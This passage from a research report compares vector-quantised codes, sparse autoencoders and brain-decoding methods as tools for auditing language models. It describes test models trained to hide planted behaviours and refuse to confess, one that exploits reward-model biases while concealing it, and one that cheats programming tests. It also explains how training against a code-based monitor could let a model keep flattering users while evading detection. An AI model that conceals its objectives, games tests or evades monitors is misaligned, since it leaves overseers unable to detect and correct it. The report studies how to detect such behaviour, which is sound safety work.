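| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | 50.3 | 43.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CLVQ-VAE | 93.2 | 35.6 | 13.3 | 30.0 |

CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in accuracy in 5 of the 12 combinations, more than any other method, though none of the five involved Llama, the largest model. Clustering caused the largest fall in three. The benefit of using two layers varied. With RoBERTa, an ordinary one-layer codebook did almost as well on film reviews, but on toxic comments it lowered accuracy by only 1.1%, compared with 32.8% for CLVQ-VAE.

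The 93.2% fall took the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to 5.9%. Since there are only two possible answers, a probe with no information would be right about half the time. One that is wrong 94% of the time must still be receiving information about the review's sentiment. Removing the code's direction therefore moved most reviews to the wrong side of the probe's boundary without erasing that information.

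In their summary, Garg and colleagues call this a drop in the model's accuracy, but it was a drop in the probe's accuracy. The test doesn't show how the altered vector would have affected RoBERTa's later layers.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether removing any code would lower accuracy as much. In eight of the nine combinations they tested, removing the code assigned to the influential word lowered accuracy more than removing other codes in use. On RoBERTa's film reviews, removing other codes left accuracy at 62.0%, so most of the effect was specific to the assigned code. But on RoBERTa's news stories, removing other codes lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%, about 70% of the fall caused by removing the assigned code, which lowered it to 9.9%. The codes for that dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so they pointed in nearly the same direction, and removing one removed much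 of the others.

This overlap probably also makes the comparison with sparse autoencoders unfair. A code is close to an average of whole activations, so it includes whatever they all have in common. The sparse autoencoders started with the average activation subtracted, so their directions mainly describe differences from it. Removing ten of those directions may change the vector less than removing one code.

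### Whether people could read the codes

Some codes reflected a word's context. In film reviews, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the words with the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second came from positive ones. Codes were less specific on average. Across RoBERTa's film-review codes, an average of 69% of the words assigned to a code came from the same class of review, compared with 50% for random assignment.

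Four language models rated how well each method's concept explained a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). All four methods averaged below 2 (fair), with CLVQ-VAE at 1.89, the one-layer codebook at 1.82, the sparse autoencoder at 1.80 and clustering at 1.68. Garg and colleagues also report a win rate of 66.7% for CLVQ-VAE, but a win means only that its average rating was higher than another method's, however small the difference.

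The human study gave clearer results. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, but not the sentences, and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's clouds and 54% with clustering's, where chance was about 50%. They also agreed with one another more when using CLVQ-VAE's clouds. The study didn't include sparse autoencoders, and guessing a review's sentiment from a word cloud is much easier than recognising a hidden loyalty.

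A readable code could help explain a model's mistake. For example, RoBERTa classified a positive review as negative. The review praised two actors' impersonations, and its most influential word shared a code with words including "fake", "parody" and "ripped". The model may have treated imitation as a criticism. Replacing the code inside the model and checking whether the answer changed would test this explanation.

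The most faithful codes aren't always the easiest to understand. Garg and colleagues compared three ways of starting the codebook: ordinary k-means, a version that clusters activations by direction, ignoring their length, and a random sample of activations. Ordinary k-means caused the largest fall in accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations. The direction-based start had the highest win rate with the judges, at 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for k-means and 25% for the random start.

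### A cheaper way to cluster

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook mainly to save memory. An earlier method, LACOAT, groups activations by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. It has to compare every pair of tokens, or about 20 billion pairs for 200,000 tokens. At that size it needed 229 gigabytes of memory, and it failed on larger collections.

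VQLC trains a 400-code quantiser on small batches of activations from the last layer. It starts the codebook with activations that are far apart and resets unused codes. After training, it assigns every saved activation to a code and averages the encoded vectors for each code to get a concept vector. The most frequent words for each code then describe the concept.

With 500,000 tokens from Qwen, VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means took about 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. LACOAT, which uses hierarchical clustering, needed about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens. VQLC is therefore much faster than hierarchical clustering, but it saves only memory compared with k-means. Versions of k-means that work in small batches would probably close much of that gap.

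Yu and colleagues used the same three tasks and the same four families of model. Their faithfulness test also removes a concept's direction, but they measure the change in the model's confidence in its prediction. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the change was 0.339 for VQLC, 0.333 for LACOAT and 0.308 for k-means. About two-thirds of the gap between k-means and VQLC comes from one combination, BERT on news stories. The three methods therefore identified directions of similar importance.

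Three language models then ranked the methods' explanations for 50 texts from each combination. On average, they ranked VQLC best in eight of the 12 combinations, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. VQLC did not rank best on any of the three Llama tasks, although its concepts had caused the largest change in confidence on all of them. As with CLVQ-VAE's starting methods, the judges did not always prefer the more faithful concepts.

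Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with a sparse autoencoder trained by other researchers for a newer Qwen model. They tried two ways of removing the autoencoder's information. In one, they labelled each token with its strongest feature, averaged the activations that shared a label and removed the direction of that average. In the other, they set the five strongest features to zero and reconstructed the activation. The table shows the change in confidence.

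| Task | VQLC code | Average for strongest feature | Five strongest features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |

VQLC did best on two tasks, and the autoencoder did best on toxic comments when it could use five features. On a Gemma model, the autoencoder's features also beat VQLC on news topics. Labelling a token with only its strongest feature ignores the other features the autoencoder recorded. When Yu and colleagues treated each set of five features as one concept, they found 176,251 concepts in the news data, compared with 399 for VQLC. A list that long would be useless to a reader, but it shows how many different activations a sparse autoencoder can describe by combining features.

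### Counting the codes for graded quantities

A single codebook becomes impractical when an activation contains several quantities that vary independently. Suppose a model represents how formal a text is as a number between 0 and 1. Fifty codes, at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, would put every possible value within 0.01 of a code.

The same activation may also represent how confident the writer seems, and any level of formality can occur with any level of confidence. A single codebook would then need 50 × 50 = 2,500 codes to record both with the same precision. Two separate codebooks would need 50 each, or 100 in total.

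| Independent quantities | Codes in one shared codebook | Codes in separate codebooks | Directions in a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 150 | 3 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 250 | 5 |

The last column assumes that the autoencoder finds one direction for each quantity and records its strength. CLVQ-VAE and VQLC each have a single codebook of 400 codes. A codebook of that size could divide two quantities into 20 levels each, which puts every value within 0.025 of a level. With five quantities, it could give each only three levels, with errors of up to about 0.17.

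The same problem arises with properties that are either present or absent. If a codebook uses only one code at a time, it needs about a million codes to represent every combination of 20 independent properties, whereas a sparse autoencoder could use 20 directions. Codebook features reduce this problem by adding several codes together.

Separate codebooks help only if the quantities they encode are separated first. Product quantisation splits the vector by position, but a model may spread a quantity such as formality across all the positions, which would leave part of it in every piece. An encoder could learn to rotate the vector before the split so that each quantity falls in its own piece, but neither CLVQ-VAE nor VQLC is designed to do this.

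Real activations are easier to code than this calculation implies, because many quantities vary together and many combinations never occur. An auditor might also need only three levels of formality rather than fifty, and five quantities with three levels each would take 243 codes. But someone would have to know in advance which quantities to encode, whereas a quantiser's codes are set by minimising the average error.

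### Rings, spokes and the days of the week

Language models represent some concepts as points on a circle rather than along a straight line. Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 small for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. They found similar circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. By altering the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

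A circle needs two dimensions, but a single angle specifies any position on it. Fifty codes spaced evenly around the circle would locate any position to within 1% of a full turn. The codes would divide the circle into short arcs, but an inspector couldn't tell from the index numbers which arcs were neighbours, and would have to compare the code vectors to discover the circle.

Sparse autoencoders also split circles in a model's activations into pieces. Two directions can be enough to describe a circle, but most points on it would then need both features to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the autoencoder instead learns many similar directions around the circle. They found the circles by grouping directions with high cosine similarity and looking at the activations each group reconstructed.

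Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. A code for each day would therefore lose less than if the model used every position on the circle. They moved an activation around the circle at a steady speed, early in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the weekday activations also formed seven clusters, with little in between.

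Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation by similar amounts. The model represented clock time mainly in a different direction, almost at right angles to the circle. Moving the activation along that direction changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, while moving it around the circle had almost no effect.

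Seven codes could therefore record the day accurately. But the prompts also mentioned 22 different hours, so one codebook that recorded both the day and the hour would need 7 × 22 = 154 codes, while two separate codebooks would need 29 in total. The strength of the representation may also matter. When a prompt left the day uncertain, the activation mostly moved along the line from the circle's centre to a day, not towards the neighbouring day. A single code for Tuesday would lose this information about certainty, but a direction with a strength could record it.

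The result covers only the days of the week, which have seven distinct names. Gupta and colleagues list reports of curved representations for numbers, places, dates, colours and beliefs, and these could be continuous. They recommend testing each one instead of assuming that every point on a smooth curve drawn through the data is meaningful.

### The part that the codes leave out

An activation is the sum of what its code reconstructs and a remainder. When researchers fit a codebook to a finished model, the remainder is missing from the log, but the model still uses it. Later layers would not receive the remainder if the codebook were built into the model as a bottleneck.

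As with LaBraM's tokeniser, two inputs with the same codes could therefore produce different answers, for example because one activation has a small additional component that makes the model flatter the user. The log would look normal, because the quantiser gives every activation a code, however poor the match. A choice among 400 codes carries at most 8.6 bits, whereas a Llama-2-7B activation contains 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that may be noise or repetition, but an auditor can't tell from the codes how much of it matters.

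CLVQ-VAE makes this harder to judge because its decoder receives the activations from before the lookup as well as the codes. Garg and colleagues included these activations so that the codes could concentrate on higher-level concepts. Without this second input, the codes were less distinct in eight of nine combinations, and removing them did less damage to the probe in seven. The second input seems to make the codes more useful, but it also means that the decoder could predict the higher layer accurately even if the codes lacked the information needed to do so.

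VQLC reconstructs activations from codes alone, so its reconstruction error measures the size of what the codes leave out, which is a poor guide to its importance. Leaving out a component that accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length adds little to the error, even if a later layer uses it to determine which country's policies the model praises. Flagging activations that are far from their codes would catch some unusual inputs but could miss a component this small.

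A more direct test is to replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The evaluations of CLVQ-VAE and VQLC do not include this test. Tamkin and colleagues did something close to it when they added codebooks to frozen models. Those models became much less accurate, so they must have depended on information that the codes discarded. A codebook at a single layer would probably reduce accuracy less than codebooks on every attention head.

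Sparse autoencoders also leave a remainder, and the same test works for them. A good average score would be only partly reassuring, because a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million would barely affect it. To check for flattery or hidden loyalty, an auditor would need to repeat the substitution on prompts that bring out the behaviour. If the behaviour disappeared when the reconstruction replaced the activation, the codes had left out something the behaviour depends on.

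## How reading a network differs from decoding a brain

Researchers turn brain signals into codes mainly to suppress measurement noise, even out differences between people and equipment, give a language model word-like input, and turn prediction into classification. These reasons mostly concern problems that a neural network's activations don't have.

### Four reasons for using codes

The nearest-code lookup can remove small disturbances from an EEG recording, such as those from muscle tension or eye movements. But a computer can record a network's activations exactly, so they contain no measurement noise. The small variations that a quantiser would discard are part of the network's computation.

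Interpretations of a network can be noisy even when its activations are recorded exactly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to small models trained to have a known quirk. A language model judged which of the most active features had descriptions related to the quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, the noise floor was so high that it left little valid signal. The activations were exact, so the noise must have come from the features, their descriptions or the judging. Vector-quantised codes need descriptions too, so they could have the same problem.

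Differences between people matter in EEG partly because most datasets include few people. Duan and colleagues hoped DeWave's lookup would remove much of this variation, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained one transformer on codes from many kinds of recording. An auditor, however, usually examines a single network, and every copy of it has the same weights.

A similar problem does arise between two networks, or two training runs of the same design, but a codebook doesn't solve it. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. In the four-code example from earlier, a quarter turn moves (0.8, 0.3) to (−0.3, 0.8), which changes the nearest code from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the two models would produce different logs despite behaving identically.

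The third reason is that codes resemble words. Duan and colleagues argue that their codes are closer to language tokens than continuous EEG features are. For the same reason, *DELTA* (2025) passes 840 EEG features through a residual quantiser and gives the codes to a language model, which fills in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. A language model under audit already takes in and produces tokens, so it doesn't need this conversion. An auditor might want a second language model to read the activations, but each code would be a new symbol that the second model had to learn. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead turn activations into ordinary text.

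Codes also turn prediction into classification, because a model that predicts the codes of hidden patches chooses from a fixed list, as *A Simple Review of EEG Foundation Models* (2025) describes. Language models already learn by classification, since they assign a probability to every token in a vocabulary. Even for EEG, the benefit can be uneven. When Pradeepkumar and colleagues pretrained their classifier to predict the codes of hidden patches, balanced accuracy improved, but Cohen's kappa and weighted F1 did not change significantly.

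A codebook still gives an auditor a vocabulary to list and search, even when there is no noise to remove. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) notes that neural recordings, unlike language, have no predefined vocabulary, which makes it hard to find consistent patterns across sessions, people or brain regions. A network's activations have no predefined vocabulary either.

### Access, replay and intervention

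An auditor with a network's weights can record the activity of every unit. Electrodes in the brain sample a tiny fraction of its neurons, and scalp electrodes can't isolate even one. If a decoder finds no trace of a word in an EEG recording, the brain may still represent that word where the electrodes can't detect it. In a network, any information that affects the answer must be in the numbers the auditor can record, although it may be hard to recognise and vector-quantised codes may leave it out.

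An auditor can also rerun a network on the same text and get the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If the auditor changes one word, any larger difference must come from that change. A brain recording can't be repeated this exactly, because a person reading a sentence for the second time already knows it, and may be more tired or have moved the electrodes.

Brain researchers therefore often average many trials. If the noise is independent from one trial to the next, averaging n trials divides it by √n, so 64 trials reduce it to an eighth. Zhou and Liu had to average over 64 words to clearly distinguish content words from function words, but an average can't identify the individual words. With a network, researchers can get the exact activations from a single run.

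Intervening is also easy in a network. To test a code swap, Tamkin and colleagues only had to recompute the rest of the network. Changing activity inside a human brain requires a safe method and usually a medical reason to operate. Even then, the experimenter can't return the brain to its earlier state and try a different change.

### Neuroscience methods on a fully known chip

Full access to a system may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. A simulation built from microscope images reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip starts Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They treated these video games as an animal's behaviours and each transistor switching on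 as a neuron firing.

To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first image. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of 1,565 others affected none. The table compares this and other results with what engineers know about the chip.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
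|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for only one game | Transistors carry out simple operations and don't specialise in games |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors had a strong relationship | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting that brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions had different rhythms, much as brain areas do | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
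| Test whether past activity in one region predicts activity in another | The registers, which store working data, affected the accumulator, which holds results | This is correct, but for Pitfall the method missed the effect in the other direction |
| Summarise all the activity as six components | Some components matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

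The methods found real patterns, but they did not reveal the sequence of steps that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs an operation such as addition and stores the result. More recordings of the same games would probably not have helped, because the researchers already had the state of every transistor.

If removing a code makes flattery disappear, the code might still do a more general job that flattery requires, such as keeping track of who wrote an essay. The transistor experiment had the same limitation, because disabling a transistor showed only that a game would no longer start. Tamkin and colleagues' swaps were more informative because they tested for a specific new result.

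Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier than processors, do far more in parallel, and evolved instead of being designed. They agree that these differences call for caution, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. They also accept that their experiment was narrow, because the chip only started games and nobody played them. Disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation such as addition. Newer analysis methods might also do better than the classic ones they used.

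Informal reactions to the study varied. *The Economist* called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty", according to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017). *Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, welcomed the idea of trying the tools on a system whose workings people already know. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post on the forum of the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, a reader named Subutai thought the conclusion had long been obvious and complained that the study had no good answer beyond more openness to new techniques.

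That complaint is only partly fair. Jonas and Kording recommend experiments that isolate one computation, theories to guide what researchers look for, and methods for finding hierarchical structure. Earlier work on GPT-2 small isolated one such narrow task, the name puzzle, to identify attention heads that matter for the answer. The processor study is therefore better evidence against exploring a system without a hypothesis than against inspecting networks in general.

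### Decodable information and used information

The transistors that seemed to respond to brightness illustrate the wider problem that activity can predict something without the system using that activity for that purpose. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information.

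The case for the dictum starts from the idea that the brain stores information in patterns across many neurons. A neuron that receives such a pattern could read it by taking a weighted sum. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so the brain could plausibly read whatever the classifier can.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain doesn't use. For example, researchers can decode the angle of the lines a person is looking at from fMRI scans of the primary visual cortex. The columns of neurons that respond to particular angles are about 2 millimetres across, no larger than the cubes that fMRI typically measures, so the scan should blur them together. Researchers disagree about why the decoding still works. The classifier may be picking up slight biases in how the cubes sample the columns, larger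 patterns in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image.

A classifier's accuracy can also mislead researchers about which brain regions represent a feature. In one study, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, an area specialised for motion. In monkeys, classifiers applied to fMRI failed to identify faces from regions where recordings of single neurons show that face identity is strongly represented.

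Ritchie and colleagues cite examples of the dictum from influential papers to answer the objection that careful scientists don't believe it. *Canonical template tracking* also treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations. Other neuroscientists are more cautious. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex* accepts that decoding can't distinguish latent information from information that influences later processing. By Kriegeskorte and Douglas's (2019) definition, a pattern represents something only if it serves to inform other brain regions that use it to produce successful behaviour. So both sides can agree that use matters and still disagree about how well decoding demonstrates it.

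Another reply is to connect decoding with behaviour. In a shape-recognition experiment, researchers could decode the shape from two visual areas, but only one area showed decoding that depended on whether the person answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, because an area can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer to test predictions from a psychological model. For example, if a classifier's boundary resembles the one a person uses, brain activity patterns far from that boundary should go with faster responses, as two studies of object recognition found.

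The same debate exists for language models, where researchers use probes to predict properties, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. In one experiment he describes, a property had the same value in all of the model's training examples, so it was useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the activations.

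A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang also trained the probe on random labels for words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scored 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and much of its success could come from memorising words. Someone who trains a classifier to read codes could use the same control.

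Changing a model's activations is a more direct way to test whether it uses a feature, but the results have differed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, though its performance on ordinary text hardly changed, and they concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations. Removing an easily decoded property didn't always harm word prediction much, so they concluded that the features probes find aren't always ones the model uses.

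The two conclusions are compatible, because a probe can find a feature whether or not the network uses it. The choice of test also matters, since Giulianelli and colleagues would have seen little effect if they had looked only at ordinary text.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four questions about a state in a brain or network: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether later stages can use it in its current format, and whether they do. For example, the eye's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process it further before that information is easy to read. A code can also carry information that later layers ignore, even when the codebook is a bottleneck. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from the philosopher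 Jacqueline Harding, which also require information and use.

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, raise another problem with labels. Suppose every living thing in an experiment's pictures is small and every non-living thing is large. A classifier that separates living from non-living would separate small from large equally well, so its success couldn't show which distinction the brain activity represents. A new experiment with large animals and small non-living objects would help, but some other pair of categories might still match the data.

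A code that an auditor labels "flattery" might instead stand for any agreement with the user. A neuroscientist needs new scans to separate two such explanations, but an auditor can write hundreds of prompts in which the user is right and check whether the code still appears when the model honestly agrees. This makes mislabelling much easier to manage, but only when the auditor thinks of the alternative explanation.

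### Looking for something nobody has labelled

Decoding a brain is in one respect easier than auditing a model. Duan and colleagues knew which sentence each person was reading, so they could train DeWave to produce it. An auditor has no correct answer to train on, because they may not know whether a model has a hidden loyalty or which country it favours.

Belinkov considers this an inherent limit of probes, because researchers have to choose a property before they can look for it. He describes one attempt to relax this requirement, by Michael, Botha and Tenney, who learned clusters from a model's activations. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were categories that standard datasets don't usually label. A codebook also groups activations without labels, which may be its main advantage over a probe when the auditor doesn't know what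 to look for. However, a rare behaviour may not have a code of its own.

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by training a hidden behaviour into a model, much as Jonas and Kording chose a chip whose workings they knew. But *The Model Organism Lottery* concludes that how easy such models are to interpret depends strongly on how they were trained. A method that finds a planted behaviour might therefore miss one that arose during ordinary training.

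Training can also change a network in response to the method used to read it. Suppose developers notice that code 417 accompanies flattery and penalise the model whenever the code appears. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by no longer flattering users or by flattering them with activations that fall near a different code.

With a codebook fitted to a finished model, a very small change in a vector could be enough to change its code. In the four-code example, (0.51, 0.49) is nearest to (1, 0), while (0.49, 0.51) is nearest to (0, 1). The log would show a different code, but later layers would receive almost the same vector and might behave almost identically. If the codebook were a bottleneck, later layers would receive a different code, so the model would have to learn to flatter in response to it. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the codes out of the training loss.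 EEG researchers rarely have this problem, because they adjust the decoder and can't retrain the reader's brain to lower a score.

### One method on brains and networks

Methods have moved from neuroscience to neural networks before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces sparse autoencoders to the idea in neuroscience that the brain represents what it senses with a few active signals from a large set. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into such signals and found that they resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's activations. Older methods usually searched for the best combination of signals separately for each input, which takes too much computation for a modern language model, so a sparse autoencoder uses a trained encoder to produce the combination in one step.

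Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, applied one method to both kinds of system. They used k-means to group activations from an early layer of an image-recognition network by direction, so the cluster centres resemble a codebook. For each direction, they found the five images that activated it most and measured how similar those images were. A direction that responds to one visual feature should score higher than one that responds to several unrelated features.

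The k-means directions scored higher than the network's individual neurons and slightly higher than a sparse autoencoder's directions. Using 128, 256 or 512 k-means directions made no clear difference. Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to three datasets of visual responses in the brain and report that their conclusions largely held there too.

This is the closest available evidence that a codebook-like method can find readable structure in both brains and networks. But the method kept a continuous strength for each direction instead of replacing activations with codes. The score was an automated substitute for human judgement that matched people's choices only moderately well, and a high score doesn't show that the system uses the direction. The experiments also used images, which can look alike in obvious ways, while a hidden loyalty may have no such visible sign.

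*Beyond Black Boxes* applies an AI interpretability method to brain decoding by putting a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer that predicts running speed and pupil position from recordings of the visual cortex. This could help researchers understand what the transformer learned from the recordings, but a feature of the transformer isn't necessarily a feature of the brain.

Someone optimistic about transferring quantisers from brains to networks can argue that networks offer far better conditions. Quantisers have found some useful structure in brain signals despite noise, few electrodes and differences between people. An auditor of a network has exact activations and as many examples as the computing budget allows, and can test a proposed meaning by changing the code. Sparse coding has already moved from neuroscience to AI, and the state-machine experiment shows that codes in a network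 can have clear meanings that hold up when tested by intervention. On this view, the evidence about what brain codes mean is weak mostly because they are hard to test in a brain.

A sceptic can argue that the successes depend on conditions an audit lacks. ReBrain, for example, helped with seizures by removing unwanted variation, but in a network the discarded variation may contain the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Brain decoders also have known targets, and their scores can rise without anyone understanding the codes. Weiskopf worries that decoding methods are already moving neuroscience towards prediction and away from explanation. The processor study had complete access to the chip and found real patterns, but still failed to explain how it worked, and many codes in Tamkin and colleagues' larger language model had no obvious meaning. On this view, an auditor with better access will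 have longer logs but may not be able to explain the network any better.

The existing evidence can't settle this disagreement, because no one appears to have fitted the same vector quantiser to brain recordings and to a network's activations and then compared what the codes mean. Researchers could do this with an image network and recordings from people who saw the same pictures. They could label the codes using half the pictures, measure the labels' precision and recall on the other half, and swap codes in the network to see which labels predict its behaviour. If the labels that predicted behaviour also had high precision and recall, those two measures would be more credible evidence about brain codes, which researchers can seldom test by intervention.

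## Whether discrete codes would help an audit

Researchers test an auditing tool by training a hidden behaviour into a model and seeing whether investigators who haven't been told what it is can find it. As of early December 2026, no published test of this kind appears to have used vector-quantised codes. The nearest work fits codes to already trained models for other purposes. Yu and colleagues used them to list a model's concepts, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used them to study how far ahead a model plans. The case for codes therefore depends on how other tools have done in audits and whether codes would avoid the problems those tools had.

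### Audits with a planted answer

In a 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model that secretly exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Three teams found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model for testing other tools (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so newer tests use AI agents as investigators. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. They trained each version on either chats that display the behaviour or invented documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and gets one additional tool per test. After writing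 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Each pairing of model and tool gets 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the target write the user's messages, from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, from a helper model | 51.6% |
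| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

One of ten guesses can be right by luck, so the baseline score is 35.5%. The three best tools use only text. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models trained on documents, but lowered it by about 4 points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

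Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. The tool ran the target on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest features at each token, leaving out positions where those features shared no theme. It did help with one model that opposed AI regulation. Features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two of the text-only tools succeeded in 15 runs.

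Even accurate features didn't always lead the agents to the answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder found features for programming contest format, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A log of codes could fail in the same way, because a code could be correctly labelled "programming contest format" without revealing the cheating.

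Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No activation-based tool helped find this behaviour. Most of those tools read activations from a fixed set of general prompts, which probably contained no sign that the user was an Anthropic researcher. A log of codes from the same prompts would therefore not include a code for the behaviour.

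Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed outside these tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical problems directly. An earlier update in the same series reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

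Anthropic's natural language autoencoders did better than sparse autoencoders in a different audit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

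L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

They compare this with the error from always guessing the average activation. The finished systems removed 60% to 80% of that error, so the descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

Text is a discrete bottleneck, since each token comes from a finite vocabulary. Like a codebook lookup, choosing a token has no useful gradient, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of the straight-through estimator. The verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions.

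As with the VQ-VAE, the reconstruction loss does not reward readability. The descriptions are readable mainly because both copies are first trained on summaries written by another model. In early experiments without this step, some runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To check for hidden messages in the finished systems, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

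A text description can hold far more information than a single code. A 500-token description, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, could carry up to 8,800 bits, although ordinary prose carries much less. A choice among 400 codes carries 8.6 bits. Text can also relate two facts, as in "the user is wrong but the reply agrees", without a new vocabulary entry for the combination.

Codes usually go wrong by losing detail or having a label that doesn't fit every case, but the same activation always gets the same code. A verbaliser samples its words partly at random, so its description changes from one run to the next. Its descriptions can also include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

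Descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But false claims remained common throughout training. The researchers could check only claims about the input text, so they could not check claims about the model's intentions.

An auditor can test such a claim by editing the description. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, converted both versions of the description into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

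The audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, supposedly discovered at Oxford. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide this. An agent succeeded if it found that the model had learned these were documented biases. Noticing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

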